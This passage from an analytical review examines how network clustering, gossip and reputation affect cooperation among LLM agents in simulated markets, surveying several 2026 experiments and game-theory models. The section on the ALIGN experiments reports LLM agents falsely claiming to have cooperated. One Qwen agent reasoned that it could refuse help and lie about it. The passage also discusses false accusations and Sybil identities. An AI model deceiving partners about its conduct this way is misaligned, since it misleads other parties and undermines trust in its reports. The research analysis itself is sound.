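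Another of Qiu's experiments suggests why unequal numbers of connections might matter. In the scale-free network, giving the five best-connected agents a warm, sociable personality raised cooperation from 44% to 68%, and giving them a commanding one lowered it to 28%. The difference between the two personalities was 40 points, while the largest gap between the four networks was 11.

### Seeing conduct without being able to answer it

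When Qiu removed the line about how many partners had cooperated, cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25%, and all four networks finished between 23% and 25%. The networks had evidently differed only because agents learned something about their surroundings, which supports the information view.

However, the line in the prompt gave only a percentage and the majority's choice, so an agent could copy the majority but couldn't tell which of its partners had cheated somebody else. The result is therefore evidence about conformity more than about reputation. The agents also paid little attention to being cheated themselves. In separate games between pairs, the cooperation rate was almost the same without the record of past rounds (49.3%) as with it (49.0%). An agent that doesn't change its behaviour after a partner cheats it is unlikely to respond much to a third party's warning either.

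*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) comes closer to separating the interaction graph from the reporting graph. Its ten agents all run on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They all play together in every round, and only the network of who can observe whom varies. An observation link shows an agent what another agent did in earlier rounds. Agents can't send messages, so they see each other's actions directly instead of hearing reports about them.

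In one of the six games, each agent receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows fivefold and the agents split it equally. Each token therefore returns only half a token to the agent that gave it, but five to the group. Every agent learns the pool's total after each round, regardless of its observation links.

Observing others made the agents less generous. Over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less, the group could earn from about 2,600 if nobody contributed to 12,800 if everyone contributed everything. It earned about 9,300 when agents couldn't observe any individual and 5,500 when they could observe everyone. These payoffs imply that the average contribution fell from about 13 tokens to about 6. Ilami and Heydari conclude that agents mainly copied each other's low contributions.

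Zhu and colleagues found the opposite when they gave agents a public log of gossip. The results probably differ because a donor in their game could refuse a particular recipient, whereas an agent that contributes less to a common pool hurts everyone. Masuda's agents also couldn't direct their response at whoever had let them down. Wu and Silva's learning agents had to choose one action for a whole group too, and they did cooperate, but their rewards included their own reputations. Wider information seems to help only when agents can respond to a particular cheat, or when a bad reputation directly lowers their reward.

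Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of observation links at 40 and compared four arrangements. One had hubs, one gave every agent the same number of links, one mixed the agents as thoroughly as possible, and the fourth, the "barbell", joined two close-knit groups with a bridge. Agents in the barbell did worst in all three games in which individual and group interests conflict, earning 13% to 33% less than agents in the best arrangement. In the two games where agents only had to coordinate, the arrangement made no significant difference.

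The barbell resembles the most clustered of David-Barrett's ten-agent networks, the kind in which gossip did most to make cheating unprofitable. Clustering can evidently help or hurt cooperation, depending on what spreads among connected agents. In David-Barrett's simulations, agents warned each other about a cheat, and partners then avoided it. In the barbell, agents saw low contributions from others in their group and copied them. Ilami and Heydari suggest that the agents in each half developed their own bad habits because they saw too little of the other half.

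They don't blame clustering itself, because the barbell was also more sharply divided into groups than the other networks, and behaviour could spread through it more slowly. A single close-knit group without a divide might have done better.

### Networks that differ in more than triangles

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, compared small-world, scale-free and random starting networks. Eight agents each began with one dollar and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per partner and gave each partner 10 cents. Agents saw their partners' previous choices, and after each round they could drop a partner or add a stranger. In some runs all eight agents used the same model, and in others two used Llama 3, two Mistral, two Gemma 3 and two Phi-3.

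Fardnia and colleagues conclude that the random network "dramatically improves cooperation". Their figures for the mixed groups show where the improvement comes from.

| | Small-world | Scale-free | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners per agent at the start | 6.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperation, all models | 66% | 70% | 76% |
| Cooperation, Gemma 3 | 44% | 53% | 81% |
| Cooperation, average of the other three | 73% | 76% | 75% |

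Nearly all of the increase is due to Gemma 3. This is also true when all eight agents use the same model. Gemma 3's cooperation rate rises from 19% in the small-world network to 76% in the random one, while the average of the other three models falls slightly, from 77% to 76%. Fardnia and colleagues also write that every model except Llama 3 cooperated most in the random network, but Mistral cooperated fully in both the random and scale-free networks.

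The result is weak evidence against clustering, even though the small-world network was the most clustered, with a starting C of 0.88 compared with 0.57 in the random network. Its agents averaged 6.25 partners out of a possible seven, so about 89% of all pairs were linked, and a C of 0.88 is no more than we would expect by chance.

Having more partners also made cooperation more expensive. An average agent in the small-world network paid 31 cents per round to cooperate. If its partners gave nothing back, its dollar would last three rounds, after which the rules would force it to defect. In the random network, cooperating cost about 12 cents per round, so a dollar would last eight rounds. The higher cost could therefore explain the difference between the networks even if triangles had no effect.

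A much larger experiment found little difference between networks. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a human experiment with AI agents in place of the people. One network was a lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Each agent saw its neighbours' last choices and earnings, then chose a single action to use with all of them. The prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma.

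As a control, both the original experiment and the new one also replaced everyone's neighbours at random each round, keeping the number of neighbours the same. The table gives the average cooperation rates.

| Network | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Unequal numbers, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% | 31.4% |
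| Unequal numbers, new neighbours each round | 32.2% | 36.1% |

Some theories predict that networks with hubs promote cooperation. In the human experiment, cooperation settled at similar levels in the lattice and the network with hubs, and the AI agents reproduced this result. Neither result is much evidence about clustering. If the lattice is the usual grid of 25 rows and 25 columns, it contains no triangles, since an agent's four neighbours aren't neighbours of each other. People on the lattice still cooperated about 8 points more when they kept the same neighbours, which suggests that lasting contact can help without triangles. With lasting contact, the AI agents' cooperation rose by about 5 points on the lattice but fell by about 5 in the network with hubs.

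The agents' similarity to people is also limited. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open-weight models on the lattice, found large differences between them, and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation rate was closest to people's. On the lattice, its agents varied much less than people did, with a standard deviation of 7 points instead of 17, and those that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. So even if clustering makes people cooperate more, we can't assume it does the same for AI agents with a similar average cooperation rate.

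### Clusters that cooperators build

When agents can change partners, clustering may result from cooperation instead of causing it. This is the main difficulty in interpreting RepuNet, the reputation system that Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Their 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini and began with no links. Some were prompted to care about the group, and others to be self-interested.

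After each meeting, an agent writes an opinion of the other, scores it between −1 and 1, and decides whether to keep it as a future partner. Agents can also gossip, and a listener updates its own opinion and may drop a partner it hears bad things about, but it can't add an agent it has never met. Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game, first whole and then with parts removed. The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

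| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation clearly made a large difference to cooperation. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without it, but this was true only of agents that had also lost gossip. Results for agents with gossip but no reputation also varied widely between runs, especially in the investment game.

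As the agents played, those with good reputations formed dense clusters and left those with bad reputations isolated. The agents had no links at the start, so clustering can't explain why they began to cooperate. Reputations formed before the clusters did, and agents used reputations to decide whom to stay linked to.

Such sorting can produce both clusters and a higher cooperation rate even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose that 12 of 20 agents always cooperate and 8 always cheat. If they meet at random, 60% of their choices are cooperative. Now suppose the cooperators cut their links to the cheats and all link to each other, and the cheats stop trading because they have no willing partners. The cooperators' clustering coefficient, C, is then 1 and every remaining choice is cooperative, but the triangles did not cause the increase in cooperation. RepuNet probably changed behaviour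 too, since even the self-interested agents had a reason to protect their reputations. However, Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet depends on including altruistic agents from the start.

Clusters could still help to maintain cooperation once they exist, by spreading warnings between partners. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four points, about the size of the margins of error, which suggests that this effect was small. About 90% of gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive, so the agents had few warnings to pass on. Gossip might matter more in a market with more determined cheats.

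Links alone did not make agents cooperate either. In the energy-saving programme, agents without reputations or gossip connected with others indiscriminately, and only 19% of them took part. Similarly, in the human experiment, people without records connected with almost everyone and mostly cheated.

Fardnia and colleagues' single-model runs provide more direct evidence that cooperation causes clustering. Groups of Mistral or Llama 3 agents, which nearly always cooperated, tended to become more connected and more clustered as they played. In groups of less cooperative agents, such as Gemma 3, both measures fell. The experimenters chose which model each group used, so the difference in clustering must come from how the models behaved. However, agents in the cooperative groups also gained partners, so some of the rise in clustering again reflects a denser network.

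To look for an effect in the other direction, experimenters could let agents build their own network, then break up its triangles by exchanging links among agents with similar reputations. Each agent would keep its memories, its score and the same number of partners. If cooperation then fell, the triangles had been helping. Exchanging links at random among all agents wouldn't work, because it would also reconnect cooperators with the cheats they had dropped.

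### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Even without a network, current models make less use of reputations than theory would lead us to expect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents:

- Repetition: the same agents play each other again and remember what happened.
- Reputation: agents get new partners each round and can see those partners' past interactions.
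- Mediation: agents may hand their decision to a third party that follows published rules.
- Contracts: agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

All four allow rational agents to cooperate in theory, but six language models playing four social dilemmas scored very differently under each. Tewolde reports the scores below in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. They run from 0, the outcome when everyone defects, to 1, the cooperative outcome.

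| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including former partners' records | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Agents did worse when they could also see the records of a partner's former partners, which is surprising because rules such as simple standing and stern judging depend on that information. Tewolde suggests that the longer histories became clutter. In their written reasoning, agents also expressed uncertainty about others' intentions far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism.

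Tewolde also points out that the agents had no way to agree on a shared norm for interpreting the records. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment cooperated much more. They read written verdicts instead of bare histories and did worse with unexplained digits, which supports Tewolde's explanation. However, the two experiments used different models, games and instructions, so the difference in cooperation can't be attributed to the form of the record alone.

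The structure of a network may affect whether agents agree on what a reputation means. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies agents that learn both how to assign reputations and how to act on them. When ten agents were all connected to each other, they settled on the same norm. In a ten-agent scale-free network, hubs and agents with few partners learned different norms, so a score of 0.7 could count as good for one agent but not for another. If clustered groups also developed their own norms, a reputation earned in one group might mean little in another.

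The high score for repetition matters for clustering too, because agents in a close-knit group tend to meet the same partners repeatedly and can punish a cheat themselves without relying on reports from others. If such a group cooperates more than an open market of strangers, repetition may be the reason. A test of clustering should therefore keep the number of meetings between partners the same in every network.

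### Small models and influential prompts

The network experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, most of them small. In many of these experiments, the wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the network. When Qiu removed the personalities, including the information about the partner's type, the cooperation rate among agents playing in pairs fell from 49% to 7%. Much of the cooperation in the four networks therefore came from the personalities Qiu had assigned.

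Fardnia and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. Cooperation was 65% with neutral instructions, 93% when the prompt asked agents to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when it asked them to maximise their own. The 89% is hard to explain as careful pursuit of self-interest. Both wealth prompts raised cooperation above the neutral level by much more than the 10-point difference between the starting networks.

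Such agents may poorly represent those in a real market, whose owners mostly want them to earn money. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected when they played a social dilemma only once, with or without extended reasoning. More capable agents might respond more strongly to the threat of lost business, which would make warnings passed through triangles more effective. But they might also be better at finding and reading public records, and so need triangles less. The existing experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

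### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments varies only clustering among agents that share reputations, and there doesn't appear to be a published study of language-model agents that does. Qiu, Ilami and Heydari, and Fardnia and colleagues all let agents see conduct but not exchange reports. RepuNet's agents exchange reports, but they form their own clusters. Zhu and colleagues' agents have a public log but no lasting partners.

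The two ten-agent networks described at the start, the circle and the two groups whose members deal only with the other group, would suit such a test. They differ in C but have the same number of partners per agent and the same average path length, so neither of these could explain a difference in cooperation.

Each network would need three versions: one without reports, one in which agents can warn only their own partners, and one with a public log. If triangles help by carrying news, the circle should do better when agents can warn only their partners, and its advantage should disappear when everyone can read the log. Any advantage that remained might come from shared partners punishing cheats more reliably, as the theory of support predicts. Listeners should not pass warnings on, because in the network without triangles a second step would be enough to reach the cheat's other partners.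 Agents should meet their partners one at a time and be free to refuse any of them, since warnings can't protect anyone otherwise.

The test would need many more runs than most of these studies used. In Qiu's regular network, three random seeds gave cooperation rates of 48%, 65% and 52%, a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If results varied that much in this test, it would take about 48 runs of each network to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Using the same set of agents in both networks would remove some of the variation and reduce the number of runs needed.

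## What errors and false reports do to cooperation in a network

Honest errors can damage reputations even without false reports. The harm depends on whether a mistake affects only one observer's judgment or also changes how others judge later deals.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the agents in a market all think well of each other until the fact-checker wrongly concludes that the table cleaner is a cheat. The next time the cleaner needs the fact-checker's help, the fact-checker refuses, as it would refuse any cheat. The other agents still think well of the cleaner, so they see the refusal as cheating. The fact-checker loses its good reputation with everyone, although it followed the same rule as they did.

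Under stern judging, the mistake also spreads because the fact-checker will think badly of any agent that helps the cleaner. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* makes the general point that disagreements multiply because they affect how agents interpret later interactions.

A rough calculation shows how fast wrong opinions spread. Suppose each of N agents decides once per round whether to help a randomly chosen agent, and everyone watches. The fact-checker's wrong opinion of the cleaner lasts until it sees the cleaner help somebody, which takes about a round. In that time, about one agent decides whether to help the cleaner. With probability 1/(N − 1), that agent is the fact-checker, and its refusal gives the other N − 1 agents a wrong opinion of it, which adds one wrong opinion on average. Otherwise, another agent helps the cleaner, and the fact-checker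 forms a wrong opinion of that agent. Each wrong opinion therefore produces about two new ones before it disappears.

Simple standing blocks the second route, because helping a bad recipient doesn't harm the donor's reputation. The first route also soon ends, since once everyone thinks badly of the fact-checker, they agree that refusing to help it is justified, and it recovers its reputation the next time it helps somebody.

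Under stern judging, wrong opinions multiply until agents' opinions of each other are no more accurate than coin tosses. An observer approves of a discriminating donor only if the two have the same opinion of the recipient, which happens half the time when opinions are random. But an agent that refuses everyone also wins approval half the time, because the observer thinks badly of half the recipients. Such agents therefore receive as much help as discriminating agents without giving any.

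Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, studied this problem in the "leading eight", eight norms, including simple standing and stern judging, that sustain cooperation when all agents share the same opinions. With errors in perception, most of the eight stopped being stable, and even when one evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably. According to Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, all eight allow a good agent to refuse to help a bad one without losing its reputation, and a bad agent to recover its reputation by helping a good one. Both rules work only if observers agree on who is good.

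### Four rules on a circle

Sasaki and colleagues simulated 400 agents on a circle and found that the choice of assessment rule matters a lot. Some agents always help, some never do, and the rest use one of the four rules to decide whom to help. Agents do the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time, and observers misjudge 1% of actions. At the end of each generation, agents tend to copy neighbours that earned more. The number of partners per agent ranged from 2 to 400 across runs. The table summarises the longest runs, with 1,000 rounds per generation and help that gives the recipient 15 times what the helper gives up.

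| Assessment rule | Cooperation under public assessment | Cooperation under private assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Very high at almost every degree | Very high at almost every degree |
| Stern judging | Very high at almost every degree | Intermediate with two partners, almost none with more |
| Image scoring | Highest with about 64 partners, then falls to zero | Highest with fewer partners, then falls |
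| Shunning | Intermediate | Almost none with more than two partners |

After enough rounds of private assessment, discriminators almost always approved of each other under simple standing, about half the time under stern judging, and almost never under shunning. Under stern judging, they split into two camps of roughly equal size, and each camp approved of its own members and disapproved of the other's.

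The collapse took time, so stern judging could still produce almost full cooperation under private assessment in runs with only 50 rounds per generation, if help was valuable enough and agents had few partners. Every agent started each generation with a good reputation, so short generations erased disagreements before they spread far. A market could do the same by letting old ratings expire, but cheats' bad ratings would also disappear sooner.

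These simulations don't isolate the effect of clustering, because on a circle it rises with the number of partners, k. The clustering coefficient is 3(k − 2)/[4(k − 1)], unless agents have so many partners that their neighbourhoods wrap around the circle. It is 0 with two partners, 0.5 with four and 0.74 with 64. Stern judging partly survived private errors only on the circle with no triangles, where agents also had the fewest partners. Every agent also observes every action, so triangles play no role in spreading news of what agents did.

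If cooperation under image scoring falls as the number of partners rises from 64 to about 250, the cause must be the number of partners, since clustering (C) rises only from 0.74 to 0.75.

### How much agreement cooperation needs

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, attribute the difference between public and private assessment to how correlated agents' opinions are. They prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent.

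Suppose Alice must decide whether to help Bob while Charlie, who may be her next partner, watches. Alice wants to refuse Bob only if Charlie also thinks badly of him. If their opinions of Bob are independent, she can't infer Charlie's from her own, so she has no reason to base her choice on what she thinks of Bob. She does best either to help everyone or to help no one, depending on how much a good reputation is worth.

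Agents agree to some extent when they watch the same events. By Murase and Hilbe's equations, if agents use simple standing and misjudge 2% of acts, about 4% of their opinions are bad when everyone watches every deal. This rises to 12.5% when only one random agent watches each deal.

Simple standing has a weakness even when everyone watches. When an agent thinks badly of a recipient, either everyone else does too, or the agent alone does because of its own mistake. When errors are rare, these two cases are about equally likely. An agent that refuses to help therefore saves the cost of helping, c, but has about an even chance of looking unjustified and so losing a later benefit, b. Refusing is worthwhile only if b/2 is less than c, or b/c is below 2. If cleaning a table costs ten cents and is worth a dollar to the buyer, b/c is 10, so a self-interested cleaner should serve even buyers it believes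 to be cheats.

Cooperation does not necessarily collapse as a result. Sasaki and colleagues' agents cooperated almost fully at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 15, although agents that always help sometimes displaced the discriminators. Murase and Hilbe cite earlier work in which these two types coexist and keep cheats out. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports a proof that, under private assessment, simple standing can be stable but stern judging cannot.

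Gossip can restore agreement after a mistake. Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, let agents observe each other separately and then exchange opinions. In each exchange, one agent replaces its opinion of a third agent with somebody else's. Let h be the share of opinions that are good, and h_G the chance that a second agent thinks well of somebody whom a first agent thinks well of. After an amount of gossip τ,

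1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ)

With no gossip, h_G equals h and opinions are independent. With unlimited gossip, h_G is 1 and everyone agrees.

Stern judging needs little gossip to become stable. If agents misjudge 2% of acts and b/c is 5, Murase and Hilbe's formula gives a critical τ of 0.11. But at that τ, agents think well of each other, and so help each other, only 56% of the time. For 90% cooperation, τ has to be about 0.77.

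Larger groups need more exchanges per opinion to reach a given τ. Each exchange removes, on average, a fraction 2/[N(N − 1)] of the remaining disagreement about an agent, so a given τ requires about τ(N − 1)/2 exchanges per opinion. For a τ of 0.77 in a population of 100, each agent would have to replace its opinion of every other agent about 38 times between observations. In a group of five, it would have to do so only once or twice, though this estimate is rough because the formula assumes a large population.

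Clustering can help cooperation even if it doesn't catch cheats sooner, because small closed groups can agree about who deserves help with very little gossip. A justified refusal then no longer looks like cheating. But different groups may still disagree. If one group thinks an agent is a cheat and another doesn't, anyone who deals with both groups will be judged badly by one of them under stern judging, whether they help that agent or refuse. Under simple standing, they can help without being judged badly by either group.

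Copying opinions at random also doesn't make them more accurate. If one agent in a group of five wrongly thinks the cleaner cheats, and the five copy each other until they agree, there is a 20% chance that they all end up wrong.

Averaging uses more of the evidence, and most marketplaces already publish average ratings. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) analyses a model in which agents average their opinions, and both opinions and help lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Only four of the leading eight rules kept cooperation stable against errors, and all four approve when a good agent helps a bad one. Simple standing is among the four, while stern judging fails even though averaging can make everyone agree.

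For example, suppose everyone has a score of 0.99 and donors help each recipient in proportion to its score. Stern judging then gives a donor 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + 2 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 has roughly doubled, and it keeps growing until scores settle at 0.5. Simple standing would give the donor 0.9901, so the shortfall shrinks slightly. A market could avoid the problem by converting the average into a verdict of good or bad before agents act on it.

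### False accusations

Gossip can also spread lies. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information.

Suppose a potential customer shares three partners with an honest seller, and each partner independently makes a false accusation against the seller with probability 0.1. If the customer acts on a single report, it will shun the seller with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If it requires at least two reports, the probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

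The stricter standard also protects cheats. In the calculation of a cheater's victims, partners refused after one warning, and the expected number of victims, V, was 1.4 with four partners and a C of 0.7. If partners wait for two warnings, the cheater is certain to cheat the first two, and V rises to 2.7.

False accusations weaken the case for clustering, because links that carry true warnings carry false ones too. Suppose that after each honest deal, a partner decides to accuse the seller falsely with probability f, and that one accusation is enough to make later partners refuse. The number of partners that an honest agent can expect to deal with then has the same formula as V, with fC in place of C:

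[1 − (1 − fC)^k]/(fC)

With four partners, a clustering level (C) of 0.7, and one honest deal in ten leading to a false accusation (f = 0.1), an honest agent completes 3.6 deals instead of 4. A cheater earns 1.5 from each victim, or 2.1 in total, so the honest agent still earns more. Cheating would become the better choice only if f reached about 0.59. The margin is smaller when clustering is lower. Without false accusations, cheating stops being worthwhile once C reaches about 0.27. With f at 0.1, that threshold rises to about 0.30.

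So clustering can survive a moderate rate of independent false reports, though these reports still harm some honest agents. Requiring more reports before shunning an agent doesn't help if the accusers copy each other. If all three partners in the first example repeat one source that is wrong with probability 0.1, the customer shuns the honest seller 10% of the time, whether it requires one report, two or three.

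Agents built on the same model can have this problem without communicating. For example, three buyers might misread the same unusual file format and all report that a correct table is corrupt. If they share a verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, a customer that waits for two bad reports will shun an honest seller 6.4% of the time, more than twice as often as with fully independent buyers.

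Zhu and colleagues give examples of language models misreporting what they saw. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help. Another agent, running on Qwen3, condemned a donor that had helped and advised others not to cooperate with it. If every agent in a market ran on the same error-prone model, extra reports might repeat the mistake instead of correcting it.

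Agents that share a model also have an advantage, since they are likely to judge by similar rules. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) treats language models' judgements as assessment rules and simulates populations that follow them, under conditions ranging from no gossip to complete agreement. If Murase and Hilbe are right, such agreement should make cooperation easier to sustain.

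Agents need to agree on a verdict but should gather the evidence for it independently, and these two aims are in tension. A market can achieve both by having buyers file their reports before they can read anyone else's, then publishing a single verdict. Running the buyers on different models would also help.

If false reports become too common, agents may ignore all reports. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. When outside information became unreliable, the players tended to ignore it. Agents that ignore reports can still punish whoever cheats them, but they lose the benefit of warnings, whether they come through triangles or a public log.

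### Liars among language-model agents

Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN, their public log of written gossip, against three kinds of bad behaviour. In the first test, they added a greedy agent that always refused to help and never posted a message. The other agents cooperated with it less as reports of its refusals accumulated, and they mostly described it negatively.

This test was fairly easy because the other agents could shun a silent agent without risking their own reputations. In the donation game, only the recipient reports on the donor, so a silent agent never reports those that refuse it. The test therefore doesn't show whether readers would excuse a justified refusal if it were reported.

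In the second test, two attackers refused to help anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised honest agents. Agents running on most of the models still earned more than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking public reports against one another and against their own experience.

Honest agents probably far outnumbered the liars. The standard game has nine agents and 36 deals, just enough for every pair to meet once. If this test used the same arrangement, two attackers would have written eight of the 36 reports, and an honest agent would have received, on average, one false report among the four about its conduct as a donor. The attackers would also have met each other only once, giving them little chance to praise each other. A larger group of liars, or one that concentrated on a single victim, would be harder to resist.

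The third test reduced cooperation much more. Donors could post their own accounts of what they had done, true or false, alongside the recipient's report. The table compares cooperation in this version with that in the original game. The last column shows how often donors told the truth about their own actions.

| Model | Cooperation, recipients' reports only | Cooperation, donors report too | Truthful self-reports |
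|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models. Average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, far above the 6% they found without gossip, but cooperation collapsed in three of the eight models. Results for several models varied widely between the five runs, though Llama's fall is much too large to be chance.

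The recipient still reported every deal, so refusals were as visible as before, but a donor could now contradict the report. One Qwen agent reasoned that in the first round, with no track record available, future agents would be unsure which account to believe. It therefore refused to help and claimed that it had cooperated. The strategy failed because the Qwen agents all refused each other and earned nothing.

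A partner of both the donor and the recipient might have settled such a dispute, because it would know from experience which of them usually told the truth. ALIGN's agents never met the same partner twice, so they had little basis for judging whose report to believe. In a clustered market, a customer could give more weight to the side that its own partners had found reliable. Nobody appears to have tested whether language models would use shared partners this way.

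### Why truthful agents may stay silent

An honest agent can still do harm by failing to warn others. Suppose each warning has a 50% chance of getting through, because victims stay silent or messages get lost. This has the same effect as halving C, as does memory loss among partners. With four partners and a C of 0.7, V again rises to 2.3, and a cheater's earnings rise from 2.1 to 3.5. An honest agent still earns 4, or 3.8 if one in ten honest deals leads to a false accusation that also has a 50% chance of getting lost.

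Honesty therefore remains the better choice in this example, but only because C was high to begin with. If half the warnings are missing, C must reach about 0.54 instead of 0.27 to make cheating unprofitable, even without false accusations.

Victims can have good reasons to keep quiet. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* notes that punishing someone through gossip takes little effort but carries a risk if the target discovers who spoke. Clustering may increase that risk, because a cheat with only four partners, all of whom know each other, can easily guess which one warned the rest. Anonymous reports would protect the victim but make it harder for readers to tell whether a report came from a real customer. A victim may also compete with the agents it could warn, and so have a reason to let them lose money to the same cheat.

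Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found that someone who has been cheated may gain by hiding it. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol deal with one another at stakes that are safe only because a cheat would lose two partners. Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, both will shun Ann permanently. Bob and Carol will then have only each other to lose, so they can trust each other only at lower stakes. Until Carol hears the news, she is still willing to deal at the old stakes, so Bob may gain more by saying nothing and cheating her before she finds out.

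If ostracism is permanent, this temptation is so strong that no two partners can sustain more cooperation than they could have on their own. In Ali and Miller's earlier example, the highest safe stakes would fall from 20 to 10, the limit when only the victim punishes a cheat, so the triangle would not help.

Their remedy is forgiveness. If Bob and Carol eventually take Ann back, Bob can still gain from cooperating with both of them later, so he has a reason to tell the truth. Temporary ostracism can therefore support more cooperation than permanent ostracism, even though it punishes each offence less severely.

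AI agents may have another way to avoid unreported failures, because an owner can program an agent to report every failed job automatically. The agent then can't decide to stay silent because silence is more profitable, but its owner still can, by switching the reports off. If the market itself recorded deliveries and refunds, it would depend less on anyone's willingness to report, at least for failures that software can detect.

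Requiring agents to report may not be enough to warn others about refusals. Every recipient in ALIGN has to post a message, but in a version of the game where both partners choose whether to help, reasoning models used a negative tone for only 42.6% of refusals and chat models for 38.2%. A neutral message can still state that an agent refused, but a reader may not take it as a warning.

### Echo in closed groups

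The sociologist Ronald Burt contrasts two views of closed, or close-knit, networks in *Bandwidth and Echo* (2001). On the "bandwidth" view, which underlies the case for clustering, more connections bring people more information about each other. On the "echo" view, people politely share the stories that fit what the listener already seems to think. Someone who doubts a colleague then hears more reasons for doubt, and someone who trusts the same colleague hears more reasons for trust, so both become more certain without being better informed.

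Burt's argument depends on human manners, which AI agents may not have. A language model might still behave similarly if it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to. Even without that tendency, several partners may repeat one agent's complaint.

One remedy is to count sources instead of messages. If each report has to identify a particular job, a customer can see that three warnings refer to the same job and treat them as a single report. In the false-accusation example, this would prevent one unreliable source from satisfying a rule that requires two. It would not help if three buyers used the same model and it made the same mistake on three different jobs.

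Exclusion makes false beliefs hard to correct because a shunned agent gets no more work from the group and so cannot show that the accusation was wrong. Even rare mistakes can eventually affect most honest agents. Suppose a customer wrongly turns against an honest seller with probability 2.8% in each round, as under the two-report rule. If the customer never forgives, the chance that they are still dealing after 50 rounds is 0.972⁵⁰, or about 24%. If the customer shuns the seller for only five rounds each time, they are not dealing about 12% of the time.

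A five-round punishment still outweighs the gain from cheating. In the example used throughout, cheating earns a seller 0.5 more than an honest deal, while losing a customer for five rounds means giving up 5. The seller would have to escape detection about nine times in ten to gain by cheating. Forgiveness limits the harm from false reports and, by Ali and Miller's argument, gives victims more reason to report real cheating.

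A market could also let shunned agents return through small jobs that customers can easily check. These jobs would produce new evidence about an agent that the group had misjudged, and customers would risk little if the group had been right. This would work less well against an agent that is honest on small jobs and steals on large ones, so customers would have to offer larger jobs only gradually.

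## Whether a trust graph can limit fake and replaced agents

Most of the remedies for false reports assume that different reports come from different agents, which is not true in a Sybil attack.

Clustering offers no protection, because fake identities that trade only with each other can have a clustering coefficient (C) of 1. Their owner moves money between its own wallets, so each deal costs only the fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average fee of 1.7 cents for settling a payment between agents. At that rate, linking 100 identities into twenty fully connected groups of five would take 200 deals and cost $3.40.

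Every link in these groups also has support, so checking for shared partners would not expose them. In RepuNet, close-knit clusters did distinguish agents with good reputations, but the experimenters decided how many identities existed. An owner can't as easily create links to agents that somebody else controls. A buyer can therefore start from the agents it already deals with and count only the trust that reaches a stranger through them.

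### Fake reviewers in a public registry

ERC-8004, the standard for public agent registries, shows what can happen without such a restriction. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. One registry gives each agent an identity and another stores feedback. A third, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running when Xiong and colleagues collected their data, which end on 13 May 2026.

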